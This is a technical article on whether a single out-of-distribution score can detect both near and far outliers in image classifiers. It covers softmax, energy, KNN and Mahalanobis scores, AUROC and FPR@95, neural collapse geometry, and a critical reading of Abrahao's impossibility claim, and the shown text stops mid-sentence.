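# Can one classifier score detect both near and far out-of-distribution inputs?

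## What are near and far outliers, and how does a classifier score them?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising that an input to a trained model comes from a different distribution than the training data. Image classifiers need this check because an ordinary classifier assigns every input to one of its training classes. CIFAR-10, for example, is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, including airplane, bird and truck. A network trained on it will assign one of those classes to a photograph of an apple from CIFAR-100, a companion collection with a hundred classes, or to a house number from SVHN, a collection of digits cropped from street photographs. Both images are outliers because neither belongs to any of the ten classes. The apple is a near outlier because, like the training images, it is a small photograph of an object. The house number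 is a far outlier because its subject and look both differ from those of the training images.

Here, whether an image counts as in-distribution (ID) depends on its class, not its quality. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, treats a blurred photograph of a dog as ID for any classifier with a dog class.

### From image to score

The body of this kind of classifier turns the image x into a feature vector h, which is a list of 512 numbers in ResNet-18, a common test network. A final linear layer multiplies h by a matrix W, which has one row w_c for each class, to produce the logits z = Wh. The classifier predicts the class with the largest logit. With ten classes, z has only ten entries, so h can change along at least 502 independent directions without affecting z. A detector can compute its score from z or from h, which contains information that z lacks.

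To detect outliers, a score condenses z or h into a single number, which the detector compares with a threshold. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a hypothesis test on one sample. The null hypothesis is that x came from the training distribution, and the detector rejects it when the score falls on the wrong side of the threshold. Because nobody knows in advance which outliers will appear, researchers usually set the threshold on ID data alone. *Detecting and Learning Out-of-Distribution Data in the Open world* (2023), for instance, uses a threshold that accepts about 95% of ID images.

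The table lists the standard scores, with signs chosen so that a higher value always means a more familiar input.

| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | max_c exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j) |
| Maximum logit | max_c z_c |
| Energy (negated) | log Σ_c exp(z_c) |
| k-nearest-neighbour distance (KNN) | −‖u − u_k‖, where u = h/‖h‖ and u_k is the k-th nearest training feature, also at unit length |
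| Mahalanobis distance | −min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ V⁻¹ (h − μ_c), where μ_c is the mean feature of class c and V a covariance matrix common to all classes |
| Maximum cosine | max_c cos(h, μ_c) |
| Feature norm | ‖h‖ |

Maximum softmax probability is the oldest of the seven baselines. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed it in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, but warned that the probability is a poor direct measure of confidence. Their classifier for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, assigned random noise an average confidence of 91%. Even so, a real digit scored higher than a noise image about nine times in ten. A detector needs only this ranking, so the score can be useful even when the probabilities are badly inflated.

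Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but raises both the maximum logit and the negated energy, so softmax discards information that the other two scores keep. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with a CIFAR-10 classifier and an SVHN house number. The maximum softmax probabilities were nearly equal, at 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 for the house number, but the negated energies were 11.19 and 7.11. The logarithm of the maximum softmax probability equals the maximum logit minus the negated energy. For the house number this logarithm is about −0.01, so the largest logit must have been about 7.10. When the classifier is this confident, the negated energy and the maximum logit are practically the same score.

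Energy is still used because it keeps the scale of the logits. *TriScore* (2026) combines it with other signals, but first subtracts from each logit its average over ID data, because some classes receive larger logits than others regardless of the image.

The remaining scores in the table use h directly. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) introduced the KNN score in the form given above, which divides each feature by its length before measuring distances. *GEODE* (Abrahao, 2026) uses the same score without that division. The two versions can behave differently. The squared distance between two unit vectors is 2 − 2cos θ, where θ is the angle between them, so the original version depends only on angles, while the undivided version also depends on length.

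Mahalanobis distance, from *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018), measures how far h is from the nearest class mean, giving less weight to deviations along directions in which the training features vary a lot. The original method also perturbs the input slightly and pools several layers of the network, but the table shows only the core formula.

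### Angle and length in a logit

A logit is an inner product, and an inner product factors into lengths and an angle. Leaving aside the constant bias that many classifiers add for each class,

z_c = ‖w_c‖ ‖h‖ cos θ_c,

where θ_c is the angle between the feature and the weight vector of class c. A large logit can therefore come from a feature that points closely along a class direction, or from one that is simply long.

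Suppose a classifier has three classes and weight vectors of length 1. Feature A has length 5 and cosines of 0.8, −0.3 and −0.5 with the three weights. Feature B has the same direction and twice the length. Feature C is as long as B, but its cosines are half as large.

| Feature | Length | Largest cosine | Largest logit | Maximum softmax probability | Energy (negated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.8 | 4 | 0.994 | 4.01 |
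| B | 10 | 0.8 | 8 | 0.99998 | 8.00 |
| C | 10 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.994 | 4.01 |

A is short and well aligned and C is long and poorly aligned, but their logits are identical, so no score computed from z can distinguish them. The largest cosine separates C from A and B, but is the same for A and B. Length separates A from B and C, but is the same for B and C.

A normalised-logit score divides out the feature's length before taking inner products with the class weights, so it depends on angles. A feature-norm score depends only on the length, ‖h‖. Maximum cosine belongs with the normalised-logit scores when the cosine is taken to the class weights. The first table takes it to the class means instead, which is nearly equivalent under neural collapse, the tendency of features late in training to gather at symmetrically placed class means that align with the weights. Maximum softmax probability, maximum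 logit and energy, computed in the ordinary way, depend on both angle and length.

Some detectors measure a feature's alignment with the predicted class separately from its norm, and use both. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) describes one called NCI, which scores the alignment between the centred feature and the predicted class's weight vector, and adds a term for the feature's norm.

### How to measure a detector

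Papers mostly report two metrics, which can be illustrated with a toy example of twenty in-distribution (ID) images and four outliers. One ID image scores 3, another scores 5, and the other eighteen score 8 or more. The outliers score 2, 4, 6 and 7.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, equals the probability that a random ID image scores higher than a random outlier. The twenty ID images and four outliers form 80 pairs. The outlier at 2 scores below all twenty ID images, the one at 4 below nineteen, and those at 6 and 7 below eighteen each. So 75 of the 80 pairs are in the right order, which gives an AUROC of 0.94. A random ranking gives 0.5. Below 0.5 the ranking is inverted, and outliers tend to score as more familiar than ID images.

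FPR@95, the false positive rate at 95% true positives, is the share of outliers that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID images. In the toy case, accepting 19 of the 20 ID images puts the threshold at 5. The detector then accepts the outliers at 6 and 7, so its FPR@95 is 50%, a poor result even though its score on the other measure is excellent.

Real results also show that which score is better can depend on the measure. With a CIFAR-10 classifier and outliers from Textures, a set of surface patterns, Liu and colleagues found that energy let through fewer outliers than softmax at the 95% threshold (52.79% against 59.28%) but had a lower AUROC (85.22% against 88.50%).

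Papers also differ on which class they treat as positive, and this changes FPR@95. In *OpenOOD*, the first version of the benchmark, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) treat ID images as the positive class, which gives the definition of FPR@95 above. Zhang and colleagues treat outliers as positive in the later version, so FPR@95 becomes the share of ID images that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of outliers. In the toy case, catching all four outliers means flagging everything up to 7. That wrongly flags two of the twenty ID images, so FPR@95 is 10% instead of 50%. AUROC is the same under both conventions.

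### Which test sets count as near and far

Zhang and colleagues assign outlier sets to three common training sets as follows. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class portion of the large ImageNet photograph collection.

| Training set | Near outliers | Far outliers |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
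| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

Whether a collection of outliers is near or far depends on which collection the classifier was trained on. In the first two rows, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are each near outliers for a classifier trained on the other. Both come from the same larger pool of images, so they differ in little besides their classes. For CIFAR-10, the benchmark excludes 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365, a collection of scenes, because their content overlaps with classes the classifier knows.

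The labels for the CIFAR rows rest on human judgement of similarity. Yang and colleagues call an outlier set near if only the classes are new, and far if the style or domain of the images has obviously changed too. *Towards Open World Detection* (2025), a survey, makes nearly the same distinction. A digit or a texture is therefore far from CIFAR-10 because a person can see that it differs from the training images in both subject matter and look.

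For the ImageNet-200 row, Zhang and colleagues instead grouped the outlier sets by how well existing detectors did on each, because ImageNet's classes are so varied that they found it hard to say which outliers resemble them. The near outliers there are the ones existing detectors did worse on, so the lower scores on them are partly built into the grouping and don't show that similarity makes outliers harder to detect. The grouping also changed between the 2022 version of the benchmark, where the far group for ImageNet was Textures, MNIST and SVHN, and the 2023 version, which counts iNaturalist and OpenImage-O as far when they had previously been outside that group.

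Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, try to assign these labels without human judgement. They measure distances between image collections using CLIP, a separate model trained on images and text, and use a clustering algorithm to sort the outlier sets into near, mid and far. The resulting labels are repeatable, but they depend on how CLIP represents similarity. None of these procedures uses the features that the classifier under test computes, so an outlier that is far by content could still have a feature close to those of the training images.

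### What it would mean for one score to detect both

Abrahao claims that once a classifier's features have undergone neural collapse, normalised-logit scores are hardly better than chance at separating near outliers from in-distribution images, and feature-norm scores do no better at separating far outliers from those images. The paper concludes that no single standard score can detect both kinds of outlier.

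Whether one score can detect both near and far outliers depends a good deal on what "detect" means. In the weakest sense, the score only has to do better than chance on each, with an AUROC above 0.5 on near outliers and on far ones. This is the sense that fits Abrahao's mathematics, which caps the AUROC of each failing family at one half plus a term that shrinks towards zero in a suitable limit.

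One could instead ask for a score that is the best available on both kinds of outlier. Zhang and colleagues are making this sort of point about rankings when they report "no single winner" across their benchmarks. Among the scores they applied to an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 classifier, KNN did best on near outliers and a score called ViM did best on far ones, but both had AUROCs of roughly 0.9 on each kind, well above the 0.5 expected by chance.

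Someone deploying a detector will care more about a third reading, which requires acceptable error on both kinds of outlier at one threshold. Suppose the four outliers in the toy case are near, and four far outliers score 0, 1, 2 and 4. At the cut-off of 5, the detector rejects all the far outliers but accepts half of the near ones. It beats chance comfortably on both, yet it would be useless where missing a near outlier has serious consequences. How much error is acceptable depends on the application. Jaziri and colleagues write that no single score "performs well" across near and far regimes, which sounds like this third reading, but they give no figure.

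The readings are not independent. If a score gives near outliers exactly the same distribution of values as ID images, a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images also accepts 95% of near outliers, so a score that fails the first reading in this way also fails the third. A score can fail the third reading without failing the first, and it can detect both kinds of outlier tolerably well without ranking first on either. Benchmark tables in which different scores rank first on near and far outliers therefore do little to support Abrahao's claim. A standard score that performed well above chance on both kinds, in a classifier whose features really have collapsed, would be direct evidence against the claim.

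## Where do inputs land in the feature space of a collapsed classifier?

Abrahao's claim concerns classifiers whose features have undergone neural collapse, so testing it requires knowing where such a classifier maps ID images and outliers. Far more is known about the ID images. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) discovered neural collapse in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* by training image classifiers for much longer than accuracy alone requires.

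Classifiers usually learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the softmax probability of the correct class. This loss stays above zero even when the network classifies every training image correctly, so further training can still change the features. Papyan and colleagues trained for 300 epochs (passes through the training data) on ImageNet and 350 on six smaller datasets, and measured the features of the training images as training progressed. Four trends appeared together in the three families of network they tried.

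| Property | What happens as training continues |
|---|---|
| NC1, variability collapse | h − μ_c → 0 for the training images of class c |
| NC2, convergence to a simplex ETF | ‖μ_c − μ_G‖ becomes equal for all classes, and cos(μ_c − μ_G, μ_k − μ_G) → −1/(C−1) for any two different classes c and k |
| NC3, self-duality | w_c → a(μ_c − μ_G), with the same constant a for all classes |
| NC4, nearest class centre | argmax_c (w_c·h + b_c) → argmin_c ‖h − μ_c‖ |

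Here μ_c is the mean training feature of class c, μ_G is the mean over all classes, b_c is the bias for class c and C is the number of classes.

With three classes, the simplex equiangular tight frame (ETF) in NC2 forms an equilateral triangle. Subtracting μ_G from every feature centres the triangle on the origin, with the class means at its corners. The vectors from the origin to the corners have equal lengths and are 120° apart, so the cosine between any two is −1/2. Each training image sits exactly at the corner for its class, and the weight vectors point in the same three directions. The classifier divides the plane into three 120° wedges, one for each class. If the features have 512 dimensions, the triangle occupies two of them and the training images do not vary along the other 510.

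With ten classes, the same construction fills nine dimensions and the cosine is −1/9, an angle of about 96°. Ten equally spaced directions can't be further apart. If C vectors of length 1 all have cosine q with one another, the squared length of their sum is C + C(C−1)q. A squared length can't be negative, so q is at least −1/(C−1).

### Why collapse is optimal

A simplified model of training explains why this arrangement appears. *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (2020) showed that the best solutions of such a model are exactly the collapsed ones, and Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, studied a version closer to ordinary training. The unconstrained features model leaves out the images and the body of the network. It treats the feature h_i of each training image as a free variable, and chooses all the features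 together with W and b to minimise

average cross-entropy of (W h_i + b, y_i) + (λ_W/2)‖W‖² + (λ_H/2) Σ_i ‖h_i‖² + (λ_b/2)‖b‖²,

where y_i is the label of image i and the λ's are positive constants. The last three terms penalise large values. They stand in for weight decay, the standard practice of shrinking a network's parameters a little at every training step.

With W and b fixed, the objective uses only the label of each image. The cross-entropy is convex in h and the length penalty is strictly convex, so each class has a single best feature, shared by all its images, which is NC1. That feature has no component orthogonal to the rows of W, since such a component would add to the penalty without reducing the loss. Adding the same vector to every row of W changes all the logits of an image equally and leaves the softmax unchanged, so the rows that minimize the penalty on W sum to zero.

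The remaining problem is to raise the correct logit above the others with the least total length. Zhu and colleagues prove that a simplex ETF is the only optimal solution when the classes have equal numbers of images and the features have at least as many dimensions as there are classes. They also prove that, when there are more dimensions than classes, the objective has no local minimum worse than the global one in which gradient descent could get stuck. *Geometric Analysis of Unconstrained Feature Models with $d=K$* (2024) extends this second result to the case where the number of dimensions equals the number of classes.

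Unlike the model's features, those of real networks often come out of a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, so they can't average to zero. The ETF is then centred on μ_G instead of the origin, which is why the formulas above subtract μ_G. Zhu and colleagues show that the bias can cancel the effect of this shift on the logits, but the angle between a feature and a class mean still depends on whether one subtracts μ_G first.

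A more basic objection is that no real network can choose its features freely. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025) partly answer this in *Neural Collapse Is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*. They prove that the best solutions for certain deep networks, trained end to end, approach those of an unconstrained features model as the number of layers grows. The proof doesn't show that training finds these solutions. It also assumes LayerNorm, which gives every feature vector the same length in their setting, so a feature-norm score would be constant there. The theorem doesn't directly cover the usual ResNet-18, which has no LayerNorm.

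### Collapse describes the training images

The unconstrained features model has one variable for each training image and none for an outlier, so it doesn't predict where an outlier's feature lies. In a real network, an outlier passes through the same layers as the training images, and its feature's position depends on how those layers respond to an image unlike those they were trained on.

In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) found that the spread of a ResNet-18's features within each CIFAR-10 class, relative to the distance between classes, collapsed on the training images but not on the test images, even though both are ID. They also point out that a network could collapse perfectly on its training set and behave like a random function everywhere else. In practice, a good classifier places most test images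 fairly near the right class mean, but a detector still has to separate outliers from a cloud of ID features, which is harder than separating them from C points.

### The part of a feature that reaches the logits

The class subspace is the set of directions spanned by the rows of W. All directions perpendicular to it make up the null space. Every feature splits into a part in each,

h = h_W + h_⊥, with W h_⊥ = 0 and ‖h‖² = ‖h_W‖² + ‖h_⊥‖².

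In the three-class drawing, h_W is the feature's position in the plane of the triangle and h_⊥ is its displacement out of that plane. The logits depend only on h_W, and so do the maximum softmax probability, the maximum logit and energy. The feature norm depends on the lengths of both parts but not on their directions.

The cosines used by a normalised-logit score are less simple. Since w_c lies in the class subspace, w_c·h equals w_c·h_W, and therefore

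cos(h, w_c) = (‖h_W‖ / ‖h‖) × cos(h_W, w_c).

The first factor is the projection ratio, the fraction of the feature's length that remains after projection onto the class subspace. A large null-space part h_⊥ increases ‖h‖ without changing the numerator, so it scales all the cosines down by the same factor. A score that divides the logits z by ‖h‖ therefore responds to the size of h_⊥. Abrahao writes that null-space features are invisible to any score derived from the logits, which is correct for scores computed from z alone.

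Dividing the logits by their own length instead removes this information, because ‖z‖ is proportional to ‖h_W‖ in a collapsed classifier, so z/‖z‖ depends only on the direction of h_W. The next table compares the two operations for three features whose class parts all point exactly at class 1. The three weight vectors have length 1 and are 120° apart.

| Feature | ‖h_W‖ | ‖h_⊥‖ | ‖h‖ | Largest logit | Largest logit ÷ ‖h‖ | Largest logit ÷ ‖z‖ |
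|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 1.0 | 0.82 |
| Q | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.82 |
| R | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1.0 | 0.82 |

Suppose P is a typical ID image, Q is an outlier with a large null-space part, and R is an outlier that differs from P only in having a shorter feature vector. Dividing the maximum logit by ‖h‖ gives Q a lower score than P, while dividing it by ‖z‖ gives all three the same score. The feature norm separates R from P but not Q from P. The ordinary maximum logit separates both outliers from P but not from each other. Abrahao's result on normalised logits concerns division by ‖h‖, so it covers scores that retain the projection ratio.

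Scores that compare whole feature vectors use more information. The KNN score on unit-length features depends on the projection ratio and also on the direction of h_⊥, which doesn't affect the cosine with any class weight. KNN on unnormalized features and Mahalanobis distance depend on the lengths and directions of both parts of the feature vector.

### Two hypotheses about outliers

Because collapse alone doesn't locate outliers, researchers have added hypotheses that do. Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023), in *NECO*, propose that outliers become orthogonal to the ID classes as training continues. They call this NC5 and define it as

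cos(μ_c, μ_OOD) → 0 for every class c,

where μ_OOD is the mean feature of a set of outliers. To test it, they trained a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and computed the average size of this cosine over the ten classes, with CIFAR-100 and SVHN as outliers. The values were consistently low and fell during training. They then built a detector, also called NECO, that scores the projection ratio using a subspace estimated from ID features.

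NC5 describes the mean of the outliers, so it can hold even when every outlier lies close to a class. For example, the three-class classifier could receive three outliers, each with a class part of length 10 pointing at a different class and a null-space part of length 1 in a direction common to all three. The class parts cancel in the mean, so the mean is exactly orthogonal to every class. Yet each outlier has a cosine of 0.995 with its nearest class, and the classifier would assign it to that class with near certainty.

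*Heads collapse, features stay* (2025), which studies networks that learn one task after another, derives two consequences of orthogonality, both about averages over a set of images. For a collapsed classifier without a bias, a set satisfies NC5 exactly when the classifier's average output over the set is uniform. The classifier can still be confident about each image, as it is for the three outliers above, whose average logits are exactly zero. Under weight decay, the mean feature of a set that satisfies NC5 also shrinks to zero. This doesn't show that individual outliers have short features, because long features that point in different directions can also have a mean near zero.

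Detection by projection needs the stronger assumption that each outlier, or at least most of them, has a small class part. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier read NC5 this way when they say it implies that outlier features concentrate near the origin after projection, but this doesn't follow from the definition of NC5. *BootOOD* (2025), which proposes a detector based on feature length, criticises many existing methods for relying on strong assumptions about the angles between ID images and outliers.

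The other hypothesis is that outliers have shorter features. Liu and Qin (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, observe that ID features need a certain length to spread out into an ETF. Training doesn't push outliers into that arrangement, so Liu and Qin expect them to stay closer to the origin. They found this pattern for SVHN images in a CIFAR-10 classifier, measuring length as the sum of the absolute values of a feature's entries, and they argue that it doesn't require complete collapse. This seems plausible as a tendency, but it doesn't follow from collapse either, because training doesn't push outliers towards the origin, and an outlier that strongly activates the same parts of the network as a training image can have a long feature.

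If either hypothesis held for individual outliers, a simple score would detect them. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) is more pessimistic about the same geometry, arguing that collapse compresses the features into so few directions that the classifier can no longer detect outliers with a simple structure. Choosing between these accounts requires measuring individual features.

### Where outliers landed in an ordinary ResNet-18

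Abrahao reports such measurements for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 in the usual way. The norms in the following table are distances from μ_G, as a fraction of the ID average. The projection ratio here uses what Abrahao calls the ID subspace.

| Images | Norm relative to ID | Largest cosine with a class mean | Projection ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID (training images) | 1.000 | 0.958 | 0.981 |
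| Near outliers | 0.836 | 0.719 | 0.953 |
| Far outliers | 0.761 | 0.699 | 0.949 |

Near and far outliers hardly differ in angle. Their average cosines differ by 0.02, and both are more than 0.2 below the ID average. Their norms differ somewhat more, and far outliers have the smallest norms, as Liu and Qin's hypothesis predicts.

In a simplex ETF with ten classes, a direction halfway between two class means has a cosine of 0.67 with each, and a random direction within the class subspace has a largest cosine of about 0.56 on average. The typical outlier of either kind, at around 0.7, is therefore more aligned with some class than a random direction would be, but its cosine is much closer to that of the halfway direction than to those of the training images. This is compatible with Ben Ammar and colleagues' finding, because outliers can each align partly with some class while their mean is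 almost orthogonal to all the class means.

The table gives only averages, not their spread. Even with an average of 0.719, a sizeable group of near outliers could have angles as good as those of ID images, and that group would matter most for detection. Abrahao does give a rough distribution for 29,850 auxiliary ImageNet images whose average geometry almost matches that of the near outliers. Of these, 13,035 had a largest cosine above 0.85, and only 1,289 were below 0.7. But those counts imply an average of at least 0.75, while Abrahao elsewhere reports 0.714 for the same images. The two cosines probably come from different calculations or different networks, so the count of 13,035 is at best a hint that many outliers have angles close to those of ID images.

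The ID row describes training images, but a detector has to separate outliers from new ID images. Going by Hui and colleagues' results, the new images are likely to be more spread out, so the gap of 0.24 between the cosines of ID images and near outliers is probably larger than the one a detector would encounter.

The projection ratios are direct evidence on the second half of Abrahao's claim, that feature-norm scores miss far outliers because those outliers lie in the null space. The squared ratio is the share of a feature vector's squared length that lies inside the subspace. It is about 90% for far outliers, 91% for near outliers and 96% for ID images, so only about a tenth of a far outlier's squared length lies outside.

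Another table in the same paper gives lower shares for an ordinary ResNet-18. The class subspace holds 72.2% of the squared length of ID features and 65.3% of the squared length of outlier features. Abrahao doesn't say which outliers these are, but they are probably near ones, because their average norm differs from that of the ID images by 0.32, the same difference the paper reports elsewhere for CIFAR-100.

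The two sets of figures appear to differ because the second doesn't subtract μ_G. After a ReLU, μ_G is long, and if it lies mostly in the null space, it adds a large null-space component to every feature, ID or not. Abrahao proves that μ_G is orthogonal to the centred class means under collapse, but the result also requires the class means to be equally long before centring. Without that condition, one could slide the triangle of class means sideways within its own plane, and the centred means would still form an ETF, but μ_G would lie in the class subspace.

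If μ_G were entirely in the null space, subtracting it would not change the length of the class part, which gives a rough check. For ID images, the average length of the class part is about 5.0 in the first table and 5.3 in the second, which is fairly close. For outliers it is 4.1 and 4.8, so centring can't be the whole explanation. The subspaces probably differ too, since the first table uses the ID subspace and the second uses the rows of W. In neither table is most of an ordinary outlier's squared length in the null space, and for far outliers the only direct measurement is the 90% that lies inside the ID subspace.

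## Why might a normalised-logit score miss near outliers?

Abrahao states the half of the claim that concerns normalised logits as part (a) of Proposition 5, in a paper of May 2026. It covers every score that one can compute from the cosines between a feature and the class weights,

score(h) = g(cos θ_1, …, cos θ_C),

where g can be any function. The largest cosine is the simplest example. Let R be the length of a centred class mean, ‖μ_c − μ_G‖, and σ² the variance of the ID features within a class. The proposition is then

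AUROC on near outliers ≤ 1/2 + ε_A, with ε_A → 0 as R/σ → ∞.

So as the classes tighten, no function of the cosines should do noticeably better than chance. For 100 classes, 2,048 feature dimensions and R/σ = 5, Abrahao puts ε_A below 0.02, which would cap the AUROC at 0.52.

The main text calls such scores "provably near-chance", but the paper contains no proof of this. Its proof appendix covers Theorems 1 to 4 but not the proposition, and it gives no formula for ε_A. Abrahao cites a companion paper, Wang and Abrahao's *Impossibility of simultaneous near- and far-OOD detection under neural collapse*, but lists it as in preparation. It doesn't appear to be public as of October 2026.

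The statement is also incomplete. It assumes exact neural collapse, under which σ is zero and R/σ is already infinite, so the limit makes sense only if the collapse is approximate. More importantly, it doesn't define a near outlier in terms of features. The only guide is a remark that "near-boundary" features which match the angular profile of ID features become indistinguishable after normalisation. By "near-boundary", Abrahao probably means features whose cosine with a class mean is close to 1, as elsewhere in the paper, because a feature near the decision boundary between two classes points halfway between their means and wouldn't match that profile.

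### When an outlier is a shortened ID feature

A normalised-logit score might miss near outliers because it discards the length of the feature. Suppose that an ID image of class c has the feature m_c = μ_c − μ_G, as it would under exact collapse, and that a near outlier has the feature 0.8 m_c. Dividing each feature by its length gives the same unit vector. Both therefore have a cosine of 1 with class c and −1/(C−1) with every other class, so any function g of these cosines gives them the same score. If every near outlier were of this kind, the AUROC would be exactly 0.5, while the feature norm would separate the two groups perfectly.

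Outliers like this are plausible. A CIFAR-100 photograph of a bus might activate the features that a CIFAR-10 classifier uses for trucks, only more weakly. In the ResNet-18 that Abrahao measured, near outliers had features about 16% shorter on average than those of ID images.

However, the AUROC would fall to chance only if practically all near outliers pointed along a class mean. Under exact collapse, every ID image has a largest cosine of 1. If a share q of the near outliers also point exactly along a class mean, they tie with the ID images and all the others score lower, so the largest cosine has an AUROC of 1 − q/2. If q is one fifth, the AUROC is 0.9. Any threshold that accepts the ID images would also accept that fifth, which could matter a great deal in use, but the detector would catch the other near outliers.

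The ordinary ResNet-18 was far from the extreme case. Its largest cosines averaged 0.958 for ID images and 0.719 for near outliers. Because these values lie between 0 and 1, the gap of 0.239 means that the share of ID images above some threshold is at least 23.9 percentage points higher than the share of near outliers above it. A score that only records whether the cosine is above that threshold has an AUROC of at least 0.62. The ID images are training images, so the AUROC could be lower for new images.

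### What happens as the classes tighten

In the proposition, the failure depends on R/σ, so the effect of tighter classes on the comparison matters. In this example, the class means have length 1, and each ID feature is displaced from its class mean by a distance d, perpendicular to that mean. The table gives the cosine with the nearest class mean for ID features and for three kinds of outlier.

| d | ID feature | ID feature × 0.8 | 0.8 × class mean, displaced by d | Outlier fixed at 30° from the class mean |
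|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.9806 | 0.9806 | 0.9701 | 0.8660 |
| 0.1 | 0.9950 | 0.9950 | 0.9923 | 0.8660 |
| 0.05 | 0.9988 | 0.9988 | 0.9981 | 0.8660 |
| AUROC in every row | – | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

An outlier at a fixed angle becomes easier to detect as d falls, because the ID cosines move towards 1 while the outlier's cosine stays the same. In a real classifier, the ID features would vary in their distance from the mean, and some would overlap with the outliers before the classes tighten. Tightening the classes would remove that overlap and push the AUROC towards 1, the opposite of what the proposition predicts.

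If the whole ID feature shrinks, including its displacement from the class mean, the angle doesn't change. The AUROC is then 0.5 at every value of d, so the score does no better than chance whether or not the classes have collapsed.

In the intermediate case, the outliers lie around a shortened class mean but are just as spread out as the ID features. The score still separates the two groups, even though both cosines approach 1 and the difference between them falls below 0.001. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, and that order never changes, because the same sideways displacement turns a short vector through a larger angle than a long one.

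Random displacements make the two groups overlap, but the AUROC still doesn't fall to 0.5 as the classes tighten. With equal Gaussian spread in all directions, the AUROC of the largest cosine tends to about 0.57 if the features are confined to the plane of a three-class triangle. If the features spread over all 512 dimensions of a ResNet-18, it tends to almost 1, because the length of a random displacement hardly varies in so many dimensions.

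So the bound holds only if near outliers have nearly the same distribution of directions as ID images. For the bound to be 0.52 for every g, the shares of the two groups that fall in any set of directions can differ by at most 4 percentage points. Otherwise, a score of 1 inside the set and 0 outside it, or the reverse, would break the bound. Collapse makes this condition harder to meet because it narrows the range of directions that ID images occupy, and the outliers' range would have to narrow to match.

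A proof would therefore have to show why training pulls near outliers as tightly towards the class directions as it pulls ID images. This could happen, because a network might learn to map anything truck-like onto the truck direction. But the unconstrained features model contains no outliers, so it can't explain why this would happen.

The numerical example doesn't help much either, because Abrahao doesn't say whether σ² is the total variance within a class or the variance along each of the 2,048 dimensions. If it is the total variance, R/σ = 5 corresponds to the first row of the table. If it is the variance along each dimension, a typical feature lies about nine times as far from its class mean as the class mean lies from the centre, so the classes are hardly collapsed.

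### The reported AUROC of 0.206

The experimental support comes from the unpublished companion paper by Wang and Abrahao. Abrahao reports that they observed "Sep score inversion" in a real ResNet-18, with an AUROC of 0.206 and an ETF error of 0.263. Sep is Abrahao's name for the normalised-logit family.

An AUROC of 0.206 is well below the chance level of 0.5. A random outlier looked more familiar than a random ID image about 79% of the time. Someone who knew this could reverse the score's sign and get an AUROC of 0.794. The reversed score is also a function of the cosines, so the proposition applies to it too. If the outliers were near, ε_A must have been at least 0.294 for that network, nearly fifteen times the 0.02 in the numerical example, and the bound would allow a fairly good detector. If they were far, the result has no bearing on part (a). Either way, the result doesn't confirm that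 the cosines carry no information about near outliers.

The result could still matter in practice because a deployed detector uses a score in one direction, normally treating a larger cosine as more familiar, and nobody can know in advance that the next outliers will reverse it. One could repair the proposition by restricting g to scores that increase with alignment, and 0.206 would then respect the upper bound. But this would require a reason why outliers should align with the classes at least as well as ID images do.

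Too much is missing to say what happened in the experiment. Abrahao doesn't give the training set, the outliers, the exact formula for Sep or the number of networks. Abrahao also doesn't define the ETF error, so it's unclear whether 0.263 means the network was close to collapse. The paper also uses the name Sep for NECO's score, the projection ratio. In the ordinary ResNet-18 that Abrahao measured, ID images averaged higher than near outliers on both candidates for the score, the largest cosine and the projection ratio. The network or the images behind the 0.206 must have behaved quite differently, or the score was something else.

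### Class-wise distances are functions of cosines

A theorem about the same family of scores suggests the opposite. Kim and Yoon (2026) observe in *MahaVar* that an ID image tends to be close to one class mean and far from the others, whereas an outlier's distances to the class means are more alike. The variance of these distances should therefore be higher for ID images. Their detector, also called MahaVar, gives a higher score to images closer to their nearest class mean and adds a term for this variance.

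For the theorem they subtract μ_G from each feature and divide by its length. Let u be the resulting unit vector and μ_c the mean of such vectors in class c, with length R, which is now at most 1. The squared distance is

‖u − μ_c‖² = 1 + R² − 2R cos θ_c,

where θ_c is the angle between u and μ_c. Since 1 and R are the same for every image and class, the distances contain exactly the information in the cosines. Under collapse the class weights point along the centred class means, so any score built from these distances is one that Abrahao's proposition covers.

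The variance of the squared distances over the classes is 4R² times the variance of the cosines. The class means form a simplex ETF and sum to zero, so the cosines do too, and their variance is just the average of cos² θ_c. An ID feature exactly on its class mean has one cosine of 1 and C − 1 cosines of −1/(C−1), which gives an average square of 1/(C−1). If all of an outlier's cosines are smaller than 1/√(C−1) in absolute value, its average square must be lower than this. Kim and Yoon allow ID features to lie up to a distance ε from their class mean, which tightens the condition on the outlier to

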